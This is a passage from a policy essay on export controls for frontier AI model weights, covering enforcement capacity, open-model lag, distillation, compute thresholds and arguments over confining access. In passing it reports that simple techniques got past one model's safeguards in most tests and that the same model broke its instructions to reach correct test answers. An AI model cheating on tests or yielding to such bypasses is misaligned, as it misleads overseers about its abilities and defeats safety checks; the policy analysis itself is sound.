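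Level 5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is only a first version of the requirements, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to meet them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers level 3 appropriate for the models of the time, because the worry is that criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Level 3 would not suit an export control, which exists largely to keep weights away from foreign governments.

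Unauthorized users can also gain access through a partner. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached the Mythos Preview model through access given to an outside contractor, on the day Project Glasswing began. There is no report that anyone also copied the model's weights, but the breach happened while Anthropic was deliberately limiting access to a few trusted organizations.

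Weights are still easier to protect than the knowledge of how to train them, because a lab can keep its weights on a few closely guarded machines, while its researchers all know training techniques that they could reveal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Audits and reporting duties

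BIS could rely on outside auditors instead of inspecting every data center itself. Besides the yearly security assessment that the Diffusion Rule required, an auditor could check who had used the weights and whether the number of copies matched the company's records. Avellar and Grunewald favor private auditors for chips because BIS has so few staff, though no accreditation system for export auditors exists yet. Such a system would need strict rules on independence, since companies would probably pay their own auditors.

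BIS could also require a developer to report where it keeps each copy and to notify officials quickly if it suspects a theft. These requirements could follow the chip rules, under which operators of approved data centers have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. China's registration requirement similarly gives officials a record of the transfers that companies declare.

Audits and reports are good at catching careless companies but less useful against deliberate fraud, because a company that hides a transfer will leave it out of its report. Avellar and Grunewald similarly rate document checks on chips as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

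### Checking who the customer is

A lab that sells weights can investigate the buyer before sending them. Avellar and Grunewald describe services that search company filings for hidden links to restricted organizations. The lab can also check whether the buyer's stated purpose fits its business. A telephone company could plausibly want a model for customer service, but a month-old trading company with no staff would be suspicious. Few companies would buy a frontier model's weights, so these checks are feasible, but they cannot show what the buyer later does with its copy.

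Foreign employees are even easier to check. When an American company sponsors an engineer for an H-1B visa, a common work permit for skilled foreigners, it must already certify whether it needs an export license to share its technology with that person. Like the rest of the deemed-export system, this certification relies on the company classifying its technology correctly.

Hosted access is much harder to police by nationality. R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited regulation, notes that new users provide an email address and fill in a form that does not ask their nationality. The provider also sees an IP address, but a cheap VPN can disguise the user's location. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad. Anthropic shut off access for everyone in June 2026 because it could not separate foreign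 users from Americans.

R Street also argues that "know-your-customer" rules wouldn't solve the problem, because they come from banking law and don't apply to AI companies. The existing rules don't, but Congress could pass similar ones for AI. Banks check passports for millions of customers, so AI providers could too. Ordinary users would have less privacy, and businesses that build a model into their own products would have the extra work of checking their own customers.

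### What a violator risks

According to *Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a criminal violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These figures date from January 2025 and still apply because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains.

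The civil penalty can be large when there is a sale. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum of $252 million for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List. If a lab illegally sold its weights for $50 million, the maximum would be twice the price, or $100 million. But if an employee gave the file to a friend abroad, there would be no price, so BIS would have to estimate the file's value or limit the fine to the fixed maximum of $374,474. Heim estimates that the computing power to train a model above the 2025 threshold cost more than $100 million.

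David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that ECRA's fines are too low to deter violators. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) compares them with fines under the law on weapons exports, which can reach about $1.2 million per violation. Raising ECRA's fixed maximum to that level would make little difference to a frontier lab.

For a lab, the more serious threat is a denial order, which bars a company from taking any part in transactions subject to the EAR. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without hearing from the company first. Officials might hesitate to use one against a lab whose models American companies and agencies depend on. They would not have that worry about a foreign buyer, but they could not imprison its managers unless another country arrested and extradited them. A foreign intelligence officer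 who steals weights and stays in their own country has little to fear from US penalties.

### What BIS can handle

BIS is small for the range of goods it controls. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testified in July that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked Congress for a large increase for fiscal year 2027, and Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gives the figures for the agency as a whole:

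| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency's budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

More money would not solve every problem. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO found that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needs. Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee that oversees export controls, said BIS had been enforcing complex new rules with outdated computer systems.

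The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 shows that the bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in the calendar year, taking 62 days on average. Its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, many for smuggling guns and other goods unrelated to AI, and it completed 53 civil cases. It also carried out 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before the goods were shipped. A check after delivery would often be too late for model weights.

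A control on weights would add few license applications, because only a few developers have models that it would cover. Judging whether a buyer's data center could resist a capable attacker would be harder. BIS would need computer security specialists for that, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

### The chip-smuggling record

The chip controls show what BIS can do when it can count the controlled items. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said on November 16 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the current administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These are mostly allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

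Estimates of the number of advanced chips smuggled into China are very uncertain. In 2025 the think tank CNAS put the 2024 figure at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Super Micro case alone suggests a large trade. The $2.5 billion in that case would buy some 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each, though the real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

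Investigations are also slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia had been charged by November 11, 2026.

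The case became widely known that month, during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang resigned for 11 days and has since faced questions in Congress about export controls. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) adds to the evidence that restricted buyers had obtained the chips.

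Chips can also get through when the rules are unclear. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American firms may have sold chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries during the year when it was unclear which chip rules still applied. The title overstates the case, since the older license requirement had never lapsed and FDD does not know how many chips were sold. But such confusion is worrying for a control on weights, because even one mistaken transfer can't be undone.

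The record suggests that BIS can build cases against large smuggling networks, but usually after they have shipped many chips. Late enforcement still has some value for chips, because a buyer who wants more computing power has to keep buying, and officials can cut off the next shipment. It has less value for weights, because the buyer needs only one delivery.

### Are there chokepoints?

R Street argues that export controls work only where goods must pass through physical chokepoints where officials can check them. A hosted model has no inventory or warehouse to inspect. This is a strong argument against controlling hosted access by nationality, the subject of R Street's article, but it is less convincing for controls on weights.

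At first, only a few developers hold frontier weights, which are stored in a limited number of large data centers. Officials know who these companies are and can inspect their buildings. Chips, by contrast, pass through far more hands on their way to a buyer, including a worldwide network of small resellers. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. They add that the US government might be able to control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while, if it combined strong chip controls with very good protection for weights.

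BIS has also enforced controls on products that are partly or wholly digital. In 2025 it fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exporting chip-design software and hardware to restricted Chinese organizations. Like an AI lab, Cadence was an established company with records to examine. The case is good evidence that BIS can punish a company for a forbidden sale, but BIS did not prevent the exports.

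The labs and their data centers are therefore a chokepoint for weights, but only while few organizations hold copies. Once a copy leaks, the next best thing to control is the hardware needed to run it. Holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in memory would take at least 18 H100s, and past chip smuggling gives little hope of keeping 18 chips from a foreign government.

Licensed copies weaken the chokepoint too, because each buyer adds another building and another group of employees to watch. If the Polish company, a Japanese bank and 50 others all had copies, the weights would be only as safe as the least careful company's copy. To contain the weights, a government would therefore have to limit the number of copies as well as vet the buyers, but the Diffusion Rule set no such limit.

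## Can the capability spread without the weights?

The capability can spread without the weights, usually within months. Even if every developer obeyed a control on weights and nobody stole them, rival developers could still build equally capable models, train on a closed model's answers, or get more out of models too small for the control to cover. In late 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one overall, and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. A control on closed weights keeps a given capability exclusive for roughly that long.

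### How far open models trail

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores older and newer models on one scale. For each major open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

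The lag at release has varied without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Other methods mostly give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of task that models can complete. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment the best closed model can handle tasks about

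2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can.

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, intentionally or not. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate for work that doesn't resemble a published test. All these figures count from the closed model's public release, and a lab may have had the capability privately for some time before that.

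### The lag in cybersecurity

Hacking ability matters more here than the overall score, because it prompted the June 2026 letter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. In October 2026 the top open model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

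The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests in the summer and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack against a company network, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that these figures do not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

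An early indication comes from Kimi K3, which AISI tested in July with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), just before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

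The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on the simulated company network, which has about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two strongest closed models.

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten shows a danger to small, badly protected companies but little about well-defended ones. Still, the gap in code execution is too wide for these limits to explain. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open models had made the debate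 over restricting Mythos moot, but that was premature for the most serious attacks.

Within weeks, it became more plausible that the capability could spread without the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then tested the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they conclude that it can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

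Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October experiment in which the model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out some multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions to get the answers, which is a reason to read its benchmark scores with some care.

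Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models of early 2026, probably a little short of Mythos Preview. Still, an open model could do much of what had justified restricting a closed model about five months earlier.

### Training on a closed model's answers

Some of the catching up may come from distillation. A lab sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The lab can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. All of this works through hosted access, so a control on weights does not prevent it.

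American developers say Chinese labs are distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

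Sixteen million exchanges sounds like a lot, but it is very little by the standards of training. If each ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, and training a model with 50 billion active weights on all of them would take about

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 10^22 operations,

or a ten-thousandth of the 2025 threshold. For a student that had taken 10^25 operations to train, this data would account for a tenth of one percent, far below the 10 percent at which the Diffusion Rule began to count a teacher's compute.

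How much ability such data transfers depends on what the student model is meant to learn. The best public evidence comes from developers who distilled openly. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained a much smaller open model, with 32 billion weights, on 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8 percent. The same small model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

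By contrast, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little on tasks that the examples did not cover. The two results are compatible because distillation can bring out a skill, such as careful step-by-step reasoning, in a student model that already has most of the knowledge it needs, but a few million answers cannot replace the pretraining text that gives a model broad knowledge.

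The dispute is mainly about how much of the Chinese labs' progress distillation explains. The number of exchanges doesn't settle this, because a few well-chosen examples can help a model more than many routine ones. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary use or testing. Anthropic has not shown how much worse the three labs' models would have been without Claude, and outsiders can't test this. Anthropic also favors tighter export controls, and its account supports the case for them. Distillation probably shortens the Chinese labs' lag, but a lab that relied on it alone would always be behind the lab whose model it distilled.

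### Why a compute threshold wears out

A threshold of 10^26 operations goes out of date as training runs grow and more models exceed it. It also misses a growing number of capable models as developers learn to match existing capabilities with less compute.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. If that pace held after January 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 would be about 2^(23 ÷ 6) ≈ 14 times larger than those BIS had in mind when it published the rule. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed the rule's compute threshold by the end of 2028.

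Nobody outside the labs can say how many models are over the threshold now. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, but it has no figure for most closed models of 2026 because their developers don't publish one. Regulators would have the same problem. Ansari points out that the existing compute rules all rely on figures that developers report, with no independent way to check them.

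The same table shows how loosely compute tracks ability:

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training operations | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Entry 4E091 would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. Six months after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched it with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the three models' scores are too close to rank with confidence. But even if the estimate for Grok 4 were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

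Amazon's Ergo suggests that the pattern continued through 2026. Raschka lists it with 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active. To reach the threshold in ordinary training, Amazon would have needed

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^14

tokens, or 300 trillion. That is about all the text in the world, by an estimate that Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites. Amazon could have reused text or spent heavily on later stages of training, but Ergo is probably well under the line. Its score is nevertheless one that no public closed model had reached before Fable 5.

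Developers can also improve an existing model substantially without starting again. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to additional training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The Diffusion Rule did count the operations used in such training, but a fairly cheap round of it can turn a model that officials have already judged safe to export into one that writes exploits.

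The threshold doesn't count the computation used to run a model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a task many times and keep the attempt that works. Caputo argued in January 2025 that rules based on training scale would become less effective as developers adopted these methods. The paper relied partly on reports that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but its argument holds without them. If an operator can make a model more capable by using more computation to run it, training compute doesn't show what the model can do.

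Kimi K3's one success in ten on the simulated network is an example. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts would be

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

AISI estimates that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. For a model of Ergo's size, 22 runs of 100 million tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, 400,000 times less than the threshold. One success in ten gives only a rough estimate of the probability, and a real company might notice the first failed attack and shut the attacker out. Repeated attempts also can't help a model that lacks an ability entirely, such as code execution on the 41 browser flaws. But where a model succeeds occasionally, repeated attempts can close much of the gap between it and frontier models.

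### How long a control lasts

If open models match a closed model L months after its release, and the control takes effect d months after that release, then the control keeps the model's ability exclusive for

W ≈ L − d months.

If officials confine the model before its release, d is negative and the window grows by the time the developer would otherwise have waited before releasing it.

Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and Commerce restricted it three days later. Raschka's scores imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the stronger model overall when its weights came out on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5's release. If Commerce had kept the restriction in place, Fable 5's general ability would have stayed exclusive for at most another 145 days. That is more than twice the 64-day lag that Raschka gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, because the gap is narrowest on the day an open model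 comes out, while a closed model's owner keeps its advantage until an open model passes it. The window would have been longer for hacking ability. With a lag of six to seven months, open models would match Fable 5 between early December 2026 and early January 2027.

Others eventually catch up with each closed model, but as long as closed labs keep improving, a government that confines each new frontier model always has some ability that others lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may keep a lead partly because they can train directly on feedback from their users. A control on closed weights could therefore preserve a lead of a few months, which would shift to newer abilities over time, but it could not permanently keep any particular ability, such as writing browser exploits, from the rest of the world.

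BIS built much the same expiry into entry 4E091 by excluding closed models that were no stronger than the best open one. If officials had judged strength by test scores, the control would have lapsed for each model once an open model matched its score. On Raschka's figures, Fable 5 would have been excluded by November 4. Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly equals, would have been at the threshold on the same day, 64 days after its release. Fable 5.2, with a score of 368 on December 3, would still have needed a license. At any given time, the entry would have covered little more than the previous few months' models.

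But the entry measured strength in operations, and efficient open models could have upset that schedule. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, uses 5 percent of them for each token, as Ergo does, and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

If published methods were as good as Moonshot's, the exclusion would have covered only closed models below 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which were under the entry's threshold anyway. Exporters would still have needed a license for Fable 5, if it took 10^26 operations or more, even though anyone could download a better model. If published methods needed ten times as much compute, the exclusion would have covered closed models up to 3.6 × 10^26 operations, perhaps including Fable 5.2, which no open model had matched. The second case is possible because open developers don't publish all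 their methods. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with its full data recipe. BIS could have avoided both errors by basing the exclusion on test results, but it would then have had to choose the tests.

### Are a few months worth having?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denying China access to technology does not keep the United States ahead. It notes that the gap between the two countries narrowed during three years of chip controls. Chinese open models also grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 percent of use among its top models. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the restrictions pushed China to build cheaper technology and give it away.

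The traffic figures show which models customers find good value, not which are most capable. The narrowing gap is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the narrowing, since nobody knows how close Chinese labs would be with unlimited chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the release of GLM-5.2 just after the June letter as a response to it. Z.ai may well have timed or advertised the release with the letter in mind, but it must have trained the model before the letter existed. Their article appeared three weeks before the Kimi K3 assessment, which showed a larger gap in dangerous abilities than their description of Chinese models as "at or near the frontier" suggests. They have good reason to say that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but a policy meant only to delay the spread could still succeed.

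In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For closed weights, these are the few labs that hold copies, which leaves the United States dependent on what labs elsewhere decide to publish. If Moonshot or Z.ai publishes an equally capable model, the American control on the closed one will protect little, and China's draft rules would do little to prevent this.

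Delay is most useful where defenders can use the time to remove the danger, and software is the clearest case. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The members of Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for some months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and Fasano and colleagues report that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers with GLM-5.3 cannot exploit any that companies have already patched. However, the figure is Anthropic's account of its own program, and it counts vulnerabilities that were found, whether or not they have been fixed.

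The Firefox experiment shows how defenders can waste that time by installing fixes slowly. Once a model can turn a published fix into an attack for $1,000, systems are exposed from the day the fix is published until it is installed. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Six months of exclusivity does little for a hospital that installs updates once a year, and it doesn't help defenders who are shut out of the model, as they were in June 2026.

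The case for delay is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than the three to seven months by which open models trail closed ones. If a closed model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, confining its weights would postpone the danger. Governments would have to use that time for slower measures that still work after an open model has caught up, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

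## Who gains and who loses when access is confined?

Confining a frontier model makes people safer only if it hampers attackers more than defenders. The developer, its government and the approved customers gain either way, because they have an ability others lack. In June 2026 the American restrictions cut off allied governments and security researchers, while attackers could still use other models.

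### The case for few holders

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, sort dual-use technologies by whether they help attackers or defenders more. They argue that technologies that favor defenders should spread freely, but those that favor attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. They put AI's help with biological weapons and with attacks on infrastructure in the restricted group, because defenders in both areas respond slowly. A virus can spread long before anyone develops a cure, and a power company may run the same software for decades without updating it because it cannot stop the system or the software's maker has gone out of business. They describe an attack in which hackers switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

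Few groups can carry out mass-casualty attacks today. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a similar group with AI advice could do far more harm.

The number of holders matters because any of them can lose its copy. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak is

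1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 5 percent for five holders and 41 percent for 52. The 1 percent is invented, but the risk grows quickly with the number of copies at any plausible rate.

Confinement also gives governments time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect confinement to last, but they think governments could use the delay to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

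A government that controls access can also demand better security in return. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for an agreement on a five-gigawatt AI campus. That deal depended on chips, but the Diffusion Rule applied the same kind of leverage to weights by requiring guards, staff checks and yearly audits for recipients to get them without a license.

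*Superintelligence Strategy* gives little support for a list of favored countries. Its nonproliferation measures are aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. The paper argues that labs could not plausibly keep their weights from a rival superpower, since the effort could take years and would drive out much of their staff. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. The paper's measures would let a virologist with a legitimate need use abilities that an anonymous account could not. These arguments give no reason to refuse access to a Polish telephone company, or to keep a British employee of Anthropic from using the company's own model.

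The paper also suggests that publishing dangerous weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists could download published weights. The Diffusion Rule had nearly the opposite priorities: it restricted private copies and exempted publication.

### The case for resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, urges governments to reject nonproliferation. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and a state can easily afford the training. As training gets cheaper, officials have to watch more people to enforce the same restriction, and malicious developers can ignore a license requirement. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium.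 Advanced chips come closest, which is an argument for controlling chips rather than weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that confinement creates single points of failure. If many applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies have full access to frontier models, only their researchers can do some kinds of safety research. And a society that relies on keeping a model secret is badly prepared when someone steals it.

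Critics of confining access would rather invest in resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Software companies can pay people who report bugs, and governments can have experts use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids. Governments can also guard against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, including an open one from another country.

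### Where the two sides disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that automated bug-finding tends to favor defenders. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that this is true of Chrome, which Google updates constantly, but not of a water utility running old software. The reply is persuasive, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of it in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they concede that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk. But confining access does not repair any of those systems, and if it gives defenders a few months at most, the repairs are urgent either way.

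Both sides accept that a short delay can help if defenders get the model first. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, though they doubt that is the future to plan for. In practice, the two sides disagree about how governments would use the delay. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope officials would use it to strengthen defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan expect officials to seek wider powers instead, because a government that wants confinement to hold would next have to restrict open models and hosted access. They point out that the executive branch can act alone to restrict a company, while resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies.

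The American record in 2026 fits the more pessimistic expectation. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main civilian cyber defense agency while tightening control over Mythos. The cut was only a proposal, but a government that confines a hacking model to buy time should be spending more on defense.

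### Allies who lost access

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Évian-les-Bains, France, three days after Anthropic switched off its models. French President Emmanuel Macron said publicly that Europe could not depend on AI that might disappear from one day to the next, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026).

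Macron and the European Commission mainly wanted to be among those allowed access, like the governments that complained about chip caps in 2025, and did not oppose confinement as such. Macron said democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes, Newsday reports. The Commission accepted that serious risks justify some restrictions but said these should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026).

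Woodward and Rogoyski explain that losing access is dangerous because an attacker can use an open model or open an ordinary account under false pretenses, while a foreign government's decision can take the best models away from defenders. A dependent country may therefore face near-frontier attacks without frontier tools of its own. It also loses productivity. In June, companies that had built the two models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, even if they had bought access through a large cloud provider.

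One response is to build domestic AI. There is a precedent in satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate, because it becomes outdated within months and each generation costs more. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders this year would have to spend

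3.5^3 ≈ 43

times as much three years later.

The existing programs are far smaller than that would require. The EU hopes to raise 200 billion euros and build four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American cluster, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, and one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70 percent of the national projects in an index by the think tank CNAS have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so they often replace dependence on one supplier with dependence on another. Most of the large programs began before June 2026, though the letter strengthened the case for them.

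A cheaper option is to keep an open model on domestic servers, which Woodward and Rogoyski expect to cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend at least two outside suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. If each supplier had an independent 5 percent chance of cutting a customer off in a given year, the chance of losing both would be

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

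or a quarter of one percent. But Anthropic and OpenAI both answer to Washington, so one decision could remove both, and the real risk might be close to 5 percent.

Poorer countries have fewer choices. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, and chips used for AI were available in the data centers of only 30 of those. The paper argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use informal channels or less regulated providers. In one survey, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders had evidence or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. The survey was about workplace rules, not export controls, but it suggests that demand for a useful tool is hard to suppress.

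### Did defenders lose more than attackers?

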